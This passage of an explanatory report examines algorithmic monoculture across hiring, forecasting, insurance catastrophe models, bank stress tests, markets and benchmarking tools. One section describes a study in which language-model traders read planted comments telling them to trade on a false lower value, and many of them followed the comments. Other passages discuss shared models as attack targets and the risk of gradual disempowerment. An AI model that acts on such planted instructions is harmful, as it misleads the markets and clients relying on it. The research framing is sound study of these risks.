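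The best remedy depends on why the models fail. If they learned from the same flawed data, a model trained on different data may help. If a CV contains too little information to judge the applicant, a new supplier's model will probably fail too, and the firm would do better to ask for more information.

Zinner also tested what happens when different models receive the same bad input. Severe conflicts between instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common. Milder errors in shared evidence had a modest effect on one group of models and no clear effect on a newer group. A miscalculated peer benchmark is also a shared bad input, so firms using different models could still make the same mistake if all the models relied on it.

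### The case for a single algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. Raghavan also helped make the case against monoculture by co-writing the proof that a better shared ranking can lead to worse hires.

They mainly dispute the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. A shared ranking can put the applicants in six orders, and a given applicant comes last, and so gets no job, in two of them. With two separate rankings there are 36 combinations, and the same applicant gets no job in 12. If nobody knows in advance whom the rankings favour, each applicant's risk is one-third either way.

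A rejected applicant can even wait longer for another chance when firms rank applicants separately than when they share a ranking. If two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the applicants A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. Reversing a single shared ranking would have changed who missed out.

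This reply is strong where places are limited, and it shows why frequent rejection at the screening stage need not mean higher unemployment. It is weaker for loans, diagnoses and voice recognition. Ten lenders could lend to every creditworthy applicant, so when all ten wrongly refuse someone, that person's loan has not simply gone to somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would leave more people rejected everywhere if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, but they point out that this example assumes there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms than when they share one.

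Critics also worry that sharing an algorithm gives people less control over their own prospects, since someone who fails one firm's test can prepare for another's only if the tests differ. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good shared algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. Separate algorithms also favour people with the time and money to make many applications. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

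On the other hand, a single algorithm gives applicants one clear target to game, for example by filling a CV with the right keywords. Different algorithms make this harder, though an applicant could still concentrate on gaming one firm's test.

The defence includes a larger concession on information. Several independent algorithms contain more information than one of similar quality because their errors partly cancel out. But a shared algorithm could average all of their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm made the best hires, closely followed by separate algorithms, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind. However, the combined algorithm needs everyone's data, and someone has to pay for the separate assessments behind it. If firms stop making their own assessments because the shared score is good enough, the combined algorithm loses its source of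 independent information.

Hedden and Raghavan regard lost exploration as perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose a platform shows recruiters two kinds of candidate and always recommends the kind that has done best so far. If the better kind does badly in its first few jobs by chance, the platform may stop showing it and never collect the results that would correct the mistake. Several platforms with separate records are less likely to all have the same bad luck. In the simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely than a single group that shared everything to produce enough information to identify the better option. Almirall and Tucci's simulated industries had a similar problem, because uniform firms had fewer practices to learn from.

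A shared algorithm could avoid this by deliberately trying uncertain options, but each client would bear the risk of experiments that mainly help later clients. An employer who pays for a shortlist, for example, wants the candidates who look best today.

### Whether people pick up the models' errors

Even if models make the same mistakes, organisations share them only if people act on the models' answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and their errors tended to be similar, with an average correlation of 0.77.

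That figure partly reflects how the study defines an error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who independently say 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because the outcome is the same for both. The models were wrong in the same direction, but the figure alone does not show that they had the same bias.

Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to see whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they were also moving toward the truth as news came in. After allowing for that, forecasts moved an estimated 2.3% of the way to the models' answers, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with no influence or with movement of up to about 7%. The study had only a 23% chance of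 detecting an effect as small as its estimate.

Before ChatGPT's release, people already tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of question as the models. The correlation was 0.87, though across only five categories. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, but the later period had only 60 questions. The earlier pattern suggests that the models learned some common human biases from their training text, so similar mistakes don't show that people copied the models.

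The Metaculus community was much more accurate than these three models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its members had little reason to defer to the models. A manager with no forecasting record, or an organisation that applies a model's score automatically, may behave differently. At most of the employers in the pymetrics study, a low score ruled out an applicant before any recruiter could disagree.

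## How shared models can endanger insurers, banks and markets

When every employer wrongly rejects the same applicant, that person is harmed, but the employers still fill their posts and the labour market keeps working. A shared error did far more damage in 2008, when mortgage-backed securities lost value at financial institutions around the world after American house prices fell. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, points out that the whole industry had valued these securities with more or less the same models, which the credit rating agencies had made standard.

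### What makes a shared error systemic

Whether a shared error threatens a whole industry or market depends on five conditions. The affected firms have to do a large share of the industry's work. Their losses have to come at about the same time, because ten insurers that each have one terrible year in a different decade can all recover. Links between firms pass losses on, for example when one insurer relies on another to pay part of its claims. Losses can also cause further losses. A bank that sells bonds to raise cash pushes down their price, which may force other banks that hold the bonds to sell too. Finally, customers must have no other firm that can serve them. If three insurers fail and a healthy fourth takes over their policies, people stay insured.

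A shared model mainly affects how many firms make an error and when. The damage also depends on the firms' debts, contracts and spare capacity, so the same kind of error can be a nuisance in one industry and ruinous in another.

London's insurers met some of these conditions long before they had software. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) describes how French privateers attacked a convoy of about 400 merchant ships in 1693. The losses bankrupted 33 underwriters, because much of the young industry had insured the same fleet. By the 1980s, firms at Lloyd's of London were reinsuring one another's reinsurance, sometimes without realising that they appeared in several layers of reinsurance. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in 1988, the claims passed through these layers and hit firms a second time, when they were already short of cash.

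### The few vendors behind catastrophe models

Catastrophe models estimate how often hurricanes, earthquakes and floods will strike and how much damage they will do to the buildings an insurer covers. Insurers use the estimates to set prices and to decide how much capital they need. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, a firm must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

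Bermuda, a reinsurance centre, has unusually good data on which firms use which catastrophe models. Its regulator found that three vendors "practically control the entire catastrophe modelling sector". Survey figures reproduced by Heinrich and colleagues show that the share of firms using only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share using three fell from 21% to zero. By 2017 every firm surveyed used models from RMS, AIR or both.

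Individual firms were therefore using fewer models, but whether the firms had become more alike is less clear. In 2011, 94% of them used RMS, alone or with another model. In 2017, 81% did, and the share relying only on AIR had tripled to 19%. A firm that averages two models will usually get a better estimate than one that uses a single model. But if every firm averages the same two, they all get the same estimate with the same remaining error, so the safest approach for each firm may not be the safest for the industry.

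The white paper came from a collaboration between the insurer Amlin and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and its contributors included brokers, a Bank of England official and employees of the model vendors. It gives several reasons why insurers rely on a few models. A good model is expensive to build, so it makes sense for one vendor to spread the cost over many clients. Regulation can narrow the choice further. Solvency II lets an insurer calculate its own capital requirement if the regulator approves its model, and a regulator may look hardest at models that produce unexpected results. The insurer must also use the approved model in its main decisions, which leaves less room for an alternative.

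Peer benchmarks add to the pressure to conform. Consultants survey insurers about what they assume for extreme losses, and the white paper argues that someone building a model has little to gain from assumptions that differ from everyone else's. If the insurers that answer such a survey also read the results, their own answers become the norm for how bad a disaster could be. Very little would correct a mistake in that norm, because an insurer that underestimates hurricanes may not find out for decades, whereas an employer that pays too little may lose staff within months.

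In 2011, floods covered industrial estates in Thailand, which made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Companies far away lost money when their suppliers stopped work. Many insurers covered these losses, but catastrophe models left them out. Lloyd's estimated that the floods cost it £1.4 billion. The omission was widespread and the claims arrived together, but the Lloyd's market survived because its members could still pay.

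### Simulated insurers with one to four models

The white paper relies on its contributors' experience and on examples, many from outside insurance. Heinrich and colleagues tested the idea by simulating an industry of insurers and reinsurers that cover four regions. Catastrophes strike at random, and a few are enormous. Each firm uses one risk model to decide how many policies it can afford to take on. It collects premiums, pays claims and dividends, and goes bankrupt if it cannot pay. New firms enter from time to time.

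The models are equally accurate, but each underestimates the risk in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. If all firms use the same model, they all take on too much risk in the same region, and a catastrophe there hurts all of them. If the four models are used equally, only a quarter of firms take on too much risk in any one region. The researchers ran each of the four arrangements 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months each time, with the same catastrophes in all four.

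The table counts the events in which more than 10% of firms failed. Firms with the larger safety margin hold at least twice the capital their model requires, and firms with the smaller margin hold at least the required amount.

| | One model | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger margin, with reinsurance | 4,212 | 3,013 | 1,981 | 1,561 |
| Larger margin, no reinsurance | 4,385 | 2,453 | 1,686 | 1,229 |
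| Smaller margin, with reinsurance | 22,486 | 16,137 | 12,419 | 10,323 |
| Smaller margin, no reinsurance | 21,928 | 12,699 | 7,952 | 5,441 |

In the standard case (top row), moving from one model to four cut these large failures by 63%. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, so the main benefit of diversity was that fewer firms failed together. The worst events bankrupted up to about 35% of firms with one model, but rarely more than 27% with four.

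Capital mattered even more than model diversity. With a single model and reinsurance, doubling the safety margin cut large failures by 81%. Firms that shared one model but had the larger margin had fewer than half as many large failures as firms with four models and the smaller margin. But holding extra capital has a cost, because the firm could have used it to back more policies.

Reinsurance spreads losses, but it also links firms, so a reinsurer's failure can cause its clients to fail. Without reinsurance, large failures were 15% to 21% less common when firms used two or more models and had the larger margin, but slightly more common when all firms used one model.

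Customers also benefited when insurers used different risk models. In a summary of the published version, Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco report that using four models instead of one halved the number of uninsured risks, raised available capital by 50% and let about 20% more insurers survive. The 2019 draft put the increase in insurers at about 30%.

A real fourth vendor that learned from the same hurricanes as the other three would probably add less protection than the fourth model did in the simulation, which assumes that each model's blind spot is in a different region. The white paper notes that models fitted to the same historical records will have correlated errors. It also cites an experiment in which programmers working independently on the same task made similar mistakes in the same places.

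The simulated models are also equally good, so firms lose nothing by choosing an unusual one. Asked about the study for Cundy's trade press article *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*, the European insurance regulator, EIOPA, says that supervisors must also consider quality. It rejects the charge that Solvency II discourages the use of several models. Dickie Whitaker, who runs the open-source modelling platform Oasis, disagrees in the same article, saying that the cost of getting several models approved has put insurers off using them.

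### Banks that prepare for the same test

Bank regulators also use models. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses them to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The estimates help determine how much capital each bank must hold, so banks have a strong reason to care about them. In the autumn of 2025, the Federal Reserve invited the public to comment on the models through *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025).

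Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He argued that banks would put less effort into judging risks themselves and more into passing the published test. He warned that a "model monoculture" might develop, which would make growing risks harder to understand. He also expected banks to buy more of what the published models treated leniently, so banks across the system would hold more of the same assets.

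Suppose the published model predicts that office loans will lose 4% in a recession and warehouse loans 6%, while a bank's own analysts expect office loans to lose 7% and warehouse loans 6%. If the bank moves $1 billion from warehouse loans to office loans, its loss in the test falls by $20 million, but the loss its analysts expect rises by $10 million. If other large banks do the same, they will all hold too many office loans when a recession comes.

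Barr also described a feedback loop. The proposed models would project revenue partly from the banking industry's own estimates of certain income and expenses. Banks would then have a reason to make more optimistic estimates, which would bias the models over time. This resembles a client-derived norm, except that the banks would have a direct interest in pushing it in one direction.

Banks can also become more alike by following the good advice to diversify. Diversification reduces the harm from small crises but can make large ones worse. The white paper describes work by the scientist Robert May and colleagues on what happens when every bank diversifies. Suppose a bank fails if it loses more than 15% of its assets, and one bank holds only housing loans while another holds only shipping loans. If housing loans lose 20% of their value, the housing bank fails and the shipping bank survives.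 If each bank had held half of each kind, both would have lost 10% and survived. But if housing loans lose 40%, the two diversified banks each lose 20% and fail together, whereas a bank with only shipping loans would have been unharmed.

Supporters of publication had a good case too. One argued in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that openness would give people confidence in the test's fairness, and that public comments would help improve the models. The largest banks had wanted this openness for years. Hintze (2026) traces the proposals to a 2024 lawsuit alleging that the regulator's opaque models caused volatile results. The Federal Reserve was already judging every large bank with its own models, so secrecy had not created variety in the test. Secrecy had made the test harder to game, but it had also made errors harder for outsiders to find.

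In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could base new ones on models that took account of public comments. The 2026 stress test generally used the 2025 models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called the delay an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because the buffers would not reflect banks' latest risks.

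The Federal Reserve Board approved the final stress test rules on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6–1, with Barr dissenting (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average two years of results when it sets a bank's buffer. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

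Barr has reason to question that last expectation. He calculated that the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The proposal treated changes to the revenue model as largely offsetting this increase, but he doubted the offset would last.

His warning about a monoculture is still a forecast. Researchers could test it by comparing the loans and securities that large banks hold before and after the models are published. If he is right, the banks' holdings should grow more alike, especially in assets for which the published models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models. Such similarity would be more dangerous in banking than in most industries, because banks lend to one another, own many of the same assets and may all need cash at the same time.

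### August 2007

Investors can suffer losses together even if they share no vendor or regulator. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. Because the funds kept their holdings secret, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). The simulated strategy bought shares that had just done badly and bet against shares that had just done well. It lost nearly 7% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained most of that on Friday. A general market fall does not explain this pattern, because the S&P 500 index rose on the Tuesday and the Wednesday.

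Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps because it had lost money elsewhere and needed cash. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then reached their own loss limits and sold too, which moved prices further.

The simulated strategy earned more than 1% a day on average in 1995, before trading costs, but only a little over 0.1% in 2007. As investors put more money into the same opportunities, funds had to borrow more to keep their returns up. This borrowing made them more vulnerable, because a small move in prices could force them to sell.

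The funds held similar shares, lost money in the same few days and made one another's losses worse. The damage did not spread far, and prices recovered once the selling eased. Khandani and Lo could only infer the cause from prices and hedge fund returns. But the rebound supports their account, because prices would have had less reason to recover if bad news about the companies had caused the fall. They also concluded that the use of computers was incidental, since a rushed sale would have hurt any group of investors with similar holdings.

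### Traders built on language models

Lo also co-wrote a later study of whether AI traders behave alike, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied a share's true value, its recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Any sensible trader buys an underpriced share, so they removed the part of each decision that mispricing explained. They then checked whether the rest was correlated between models.

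The models' remaining behaviour was correlated, more strongly for pairs with higher scores on general ability tests. Having the same developer made no significant difference. Because of the correlation, averaging over ever more models could reduce the variance in this behaviour only by about half. If the models had varied independently, the variance would have kept shrinking toward zero.

The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would, because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of the results. The small sample could also explain why sharing a developer had no statistically significant effect. In the much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, although accuracy mattered there too.

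Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in a single share, where language models traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models. The models' similar behaviour helped here because they had good information and reacted to it correctly.

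Bad information reversed the result. In every round, each model read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When only language models were trading, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as when all trading was random. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. A model that takes a quarter off the displayed value arrives at $90, so it sells when it should buy.

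All three models tested in this market traded in the right direction every time when the comments were neutral. When the comments were misleading, Gemini did so 68% of the time, Claude Haiku 54% and Claude Sonnet 42%. Sonnet had the highest ability scores, but three models are too few to show that greater ability made them easier to mislead.

The experiment shows that language models can damage a market when they all act on the same false information, but not that their similarity caused the damage. Each simulated market used only one developer's models, and every trader received the same comments and the same instruction to use a lower value. Human traders who followed that instruction would have made the same mistake. A stronger test would compare a market of identical models with a mixed one, and give different traders different news. The simulation also leaves out most of what made August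 2007 dangerous, including lenders who demand their money back.

These results are consistent with Hansen and Lee's finding that language models follow the crowd less than people do, because traders who ignore one another can still all sell at the same time if they interpret the same news the same way.

### What financial authorities have said about AI

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed both dangers in April 2025, in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. It warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend too much or too cheaply, and that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, found that authorities were still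 at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI and which suppliers they depend on.

Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* in December 2025. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms' behaviour may become more uniform and harder to supervise as they adopt similar models. These documents describe how AI could cause a crisis, but none attributes a past crisis to shared language models.

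*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, analyses a group of AI agents built on the same underlying model. Adding agents averages out their individual mistakes, but not mistakes that come from the model. If agents defer to one another, an error by one also changes what the others do. The shared model is also an attractive target for attackers, because a successful attack may be worth more when more firms use the model, without costing more to develop.

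Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, so firms need to limit in advance how much they depend on any single model. For irreversible harm, this conclusion rests partly on their assumption that no reviewer can stop the action in time. That may be true of a trade that takes a millisecond, but a bank can hold a large transfer for an hour while someone checks it. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and describe fitting the theory to real data as the central open problem.

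### Whether the danger extends beyond finance

The strongest case that uniform institutions raise the risk of a catastrophe combines several arguments. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that critical sectors could come to depend on a few general-purpose AI models. A flaw in one model could cause failures in many places at once. If hospitals, power companies and emergency services all relied on that model, the organisations that normally help in a crisis would be in trouble too. Nagaraj and Lee add that some of the harm could be irreversible.

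*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how society could lose its ability to recover without any sudden failure. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If competition pushes both to replace people with AI, citizens may lose the power to correct institutions that stop serving them, perhaps permanently. The argument depends on institutions facing the same pressures, not on their using the same model. Shared models would make the problem worse if they left no institution that worked differently, because people would have no better example to point to and no alternative to use.

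Several steps in this argument are untested. Researchers do not know how many essential services would stop if one model failed, or how many have staff who could take over. Organisations often use chatbots for writing, and a hospital that loses its writing assistant can still treat patients. A flaw in a shared model may also appear in one task but not another, particularly if developers have retrained the model for each task.

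It is also unclear how losses would spread between sectors. Banks are linked by loans and by the prices of the assets they hold, but a hospital's wrong diagnosis does not make a power station less reliable. Uniformity also does not always make a shock worse. In Almirall and Tucci's simulation, a disruption helped the most uniform industries, though the simulated firms could not go bankrupt. The claim that a loss would be permanent is the hardest to test, because societies have recovered from many failures that looked permanent.

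The main reply is that when everyone uses the same tool, its maker can fix an error for everyone at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues, says that both improvements and defects in a shared model can spread to everything built on it. A shared tool can also make errors easier to find. Suppose a flaw affects one case in 10,000 and each of 1,000 firms handles 2,000 cases a year. Each firm would meet the flaw about once every five years and might dismiss it as bad luck. A vendor that heard from all the firms would see about 200 examples a year.

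This advantage is much weaker for catastrophe models. Insurers that cover the same coast face the same hurricanes, so pooling their records adds little information about how often the worst storms come. A correction can also cause trouble, because if a vendor raises its estimate of hurricane losses, all its clients may need more capital or reinsurance at the same time.

The harm from a shared software fault depends heavily on how quickly it can be repaired, as an accident in July 2024 showed. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, and some organisations needed days to recover.

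## Ways to keep a shared benchmark from making its users uniform

Vendors, clients and regulators can act before a shared tool fails, as well as fixing it afterwards. They can change the data behind the norm, how the tool presents the norm, how clients respond to it, or the model that makes the recommendation. Most of these changes make the tool somewhat less accurate or reduce what organisations learn from one another.

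### Older data and larger groups

The best-known rules for peer benchmarks come from American competition law. In the 1990s the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" for surveys of health care prices and wages. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge hospitals for joining a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old and at least five providers contributed to each statistic. No provider could account for more than 25% of a statistic, and the results could not let readers work out what any one provider charged or paid. Enforcers and courts often applied the same conditions in other industries, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026). Some benchmarking tools, such as Payscale's, still have similar limits, including a 90-day delay.

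The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, calling it "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing". The Federal Trade Commission had not yet done so when Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Withdraws “Safety Zones” for Information Sharing and Other Collaborations* (2023) was written, but it later followed. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked the public for ideas in February 2026, before drafting any replacement, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the response from the technology think tank ITIF, called for a new safe harbour for old, aggregated data of no strategic value.

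The most detailed guide since the withdrawal is a settlement the Justice Department proposed in May 2026 with Agri Stats, which runs benchmarks for meat processors. Agri Stats took prices, output and costs from the processors' accounting systems, standardised them and sent them back in detailed reports. The department alleged that processors used the reports to find chances to raise prices. The company's president said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026).

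| | Safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than 3 months | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days for some production data |
| Contributors to each statistic | At least 5 | At least 3 |
| Largest contributor | 25% of a statistic | Generally 70% of the data in a report |
| Who can get the results | No condition | Any interested buyer in the United States, for most of the information |

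The settlement would also end Agri Stats' sales reports and its figures for individual companies and plants. But a benchmark can meet numerical limits and still be unlawful. In a case about frozen potatoes, the department argued in February 2026 that even aggregated, anonymous or backward-looking data can suppress competition.

All these rules are meant to stop competitors from coordinating, and nobody designed them to keep organisations different. In the averaging model, a company moves toward a year-old average as readily as toward a fresh one. The average hardly changes in the meantime, so dispersion falls just as fast. Older data do slow an upward drift. If every company aims k days above the norm and the data are D quarters old, the steady drift is:

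drift per quarter = L × k / (1 + L × D)

With L at 0.25 and k at 4 days, the average rises by 1 day a quarter with fresh data, 0.8 days with three-month-old data and 0.5 days with year-old data. But older data is less accurate when conditions change. If wages are rising by 4% a year, an employer that matches a year-old median will pay about 4% too little.

Raising the minimum group size from five companies to 20 halves the drift caused by chance, but the vendor may then have to combine companies that have good reasons to differ. A limit on each contributor's share keeps one company from dominating the norm. If one company supplies 70% of a weighted average, a $10 change in its figure moves the norm by $7, so the other companies are mostly following that one.

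*DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, by Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, describes a New York State law that goes further, broadly banning rent-setting software from using data from several unaffiliated landlords, even if the data are public. A ban like this prevents the feedback loop, but it also removes information that could help landlords respond to falling demand.

### What the tool shows

Narrower peer groups keep companies from moving toward others with different needs. In the earlier example, a shared norm pulled a supermarket and a builder toward the same payment time. If the software compared each only with companies in its own industry, both could keep their existing payment times. This works only if the groups reflect the reason for the difference. Grouping the same companies by number of staff could put supermarkets and builders in the same group again. Narrow groups also tend to be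 small, which makes their norms less stable and can reveal which companies contributed data.

A range can preserve variety because a company already inside it has no reason to move. The five employers from the first section pay receptionists $34,000, $37,000, $40,000, $43,000 and $46,000. If they all adopt the median, the differences disappear. If the tool instead shows only the middle half of salaries, $37,000 to $43,000, and the two employers outside it move to the nearest end, the average distance from the median falls from $3,600 to $2,400. It then stays there, because the middle half of the new salaries is still $37,000 to $43,000.

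The vendor's choice of range strongly affects how similar the salaries become. If the tool shows the average plus or minus one standard deviation, the first range is about $35,800 to $44,200. Once the two outer employers move their salaries to the ends of that range, the standard deviation is smaller, so the next range is narrower. Repeated updates would eventually bring all five salaries together.

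Adding a range beside the median may not help. The payroll tool in the study by Cullen and colleagues displayed several percentiles, and salaries still gathered around the highlighted median. A vendor could leave the median out, but some clients would lose useful information. When employers in that study saw the median for low-skill jobs, average pay rose by at least 5%. If they had seen only a range, some might have settled for its lower end. A vendor could instead show the median the first time a client looks up a job and only a range afterwards. The client would still learn the median, but wouldn't receive a new target every quarter. This idea would need to be tested, since the payroll study did not vary the display.

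A vendor could also report results instead of common practice. A pay tool might show how many new hires stayed for a year at each salary level, so that an employer could decide whether paying more was worth the cost. The Cochrane review gives this some support, because comparison with top performers was associated with larger improvements in health care. But firms that keep their staff may have better managers as well as higher pay, and a simple chart would then overstate the effect of pay. If every employer copies the firm with the best retention, their practices may also become more alike, even if they improve.

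### Getting clients to judge for themselves

In the averaging model, clients keep more of their useful differences if they respond more strongly to what suits them. Almirall and Tucci's simulated firms similarly checked how a shared practice would perform in their own case, but the researchers did not test the effect of that check separately.

The insurance white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party suggests that people in a meeting write down their views before the discussion, so that the first figure they hear has less influence. An employer could similarly record what it plans to pay, and why, before opening the benchmark.

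The white paper also warns about checking only results that look wrong. Many employers would question a salary 20% above the median and approve one at the median without checking it. Such reviews can move salaries toward the norm but never away from it. Checking a random sample of ordinary-looking decisions would correct this, but it would take staff time. In the white paper's fictional example, an insurer checks about one decision in a thousand.

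Defaults matter when software recommends an action. RealPage's settlement requires each landlord to set its own limits for automatic acceptance, and Albertson and colleagues expect enforcers to examine how easily users of other pricing tools can choose a different price. But someone who has to approve each recommendation may approve every one. The white paper's measure of "autopilot" is the number of key figures that arrive too often for anyone to review and challenge them, for example every week. By that standard, daily rent recommendations encourage landlords to accept out of habit, even if rejecting one is easy. Weekly or monthly recommendations would leave more time for judgement, but landlords would react more slowly when demand fell.

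### Adding chance to decisions

When many organisations rely on one model, they can make its decisions less uniform by adding randomness. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for this when there are too few jobs, loans or other goods for everyone. Their argument draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that people with unequal claims to something should each have a chance of getting it in proportion to the strength of their claim.

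Suppose ten lenders share a credit score and all refuse anyone just below the cut-off. If each lender instead approves 30% of these borderline applicants at random, one who applies to all ten has a 2.8% chance of being rejected by every lender. Each lender must make its own random draw, because if the score's vendor draws once and sends the result to every lender, the applicant still gets ten identical answers.

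The same lottery also helps applicants who will not repay. About 97% of borderline applicants who try all ten lenders will get a loan, which almost removes the cut-off. If each lender's lottery gave them a 5% chance, about 40% would get one. No lender can set the overall rate alone, because it depends on how many lenders each person tries and how many of those lenders hold lotteries.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some candidates are better qualified than others. They argue that even if it does, adding chance need not make the outcome fairer. Suppose two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%. Giving the job to the stronger candidate outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. This objection applies more to careless randomisation than to a lottery that follows Broome's proportions, but a firm would need good estimates of merit to run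 such a lottery.

The case based on learning is stronger. A lender that never approves borderline applicants never finds out how many would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan describe a hiring study based on a large company's records, in which an algorithm gave extra weight to candidates it was unsure about. It selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that chose the candidates with the highest estimates. This method explores deliberately rather than at random, but like a lottery, it gives the company a chance to correct a mistaken view of some candidates. Random differences among users can also provide some exploration without a deliberate experiment, which reduces the amount of randomness a system needs to add.

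### Several models from one set of data

A vendor might instead try to give its clients models that make different mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They study yes-or-no decisions with a correct answer, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan.

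A number called a seed determines the random choices made in training a model. If a model makes a mistake about an applicant but most seeds would have led to the right answer, retraining with a new seed may fix it. But if the data contain nobody like the applicant, every seed may lead to the same mistake.

The method is to train on the same data several times, with a new seed each time. It needs a pointwise replicable algorithm, meaning one that, when run with the same seed on two different random samples, gives the same answer about any particular person except with a small probability ρ. The algorithm's mistakes therefore depend mainly on the seed and not on the sample, so training with new seeds gives an applicant new chances even though the data is the same.

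Let q be the chance that a single run gets an applicant wrong, and suppose it is below one-half. For k models, the main theorem guarantees:

chance that all k models err ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

The 2q allows for bad seeds, which would give the wrong result for the applicant on more than half of all samples. At most a share 2q of seeds can be bad. The √ρ allows for a sample that makes some seeds behave unusually, and the guarantee holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples.

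If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, five models all fail the applicant at most 0.24% of the time, compared with 10% if five firms share one model. But the guarantee holds for only nine samples in ten, and a vendor cannot tell whether its own sample is among them. Lowering ρ extends the guarantee to more samples, but the data needed grow roughly with 1/ρ², so cutting ρ to a tenth could take around a hundred times as much data.

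Training each model on separate data is usually the better option. If each of five models learns from its own independent sample and has the same 10% error rate, all five fail the same applicant only 0.001% of the time. Cohen and colleagues recommend this approach unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. Using separate samples requires five times as much data, or else each model learns from less and becomes less accurate. Splitting the existing data can still be worthwhile in some settings. When a perfect rule exists within the type of model being trained, two models trained on half the data each have a better worst-case guarantee against failing together than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

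Retraining cannot supply information that is missing from the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members are creditworthy for unusual reasons. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case every model trained on it may reject the whole group. With 3,000 people the chance falls to 5%, and with 7,000 to about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this need for more data.

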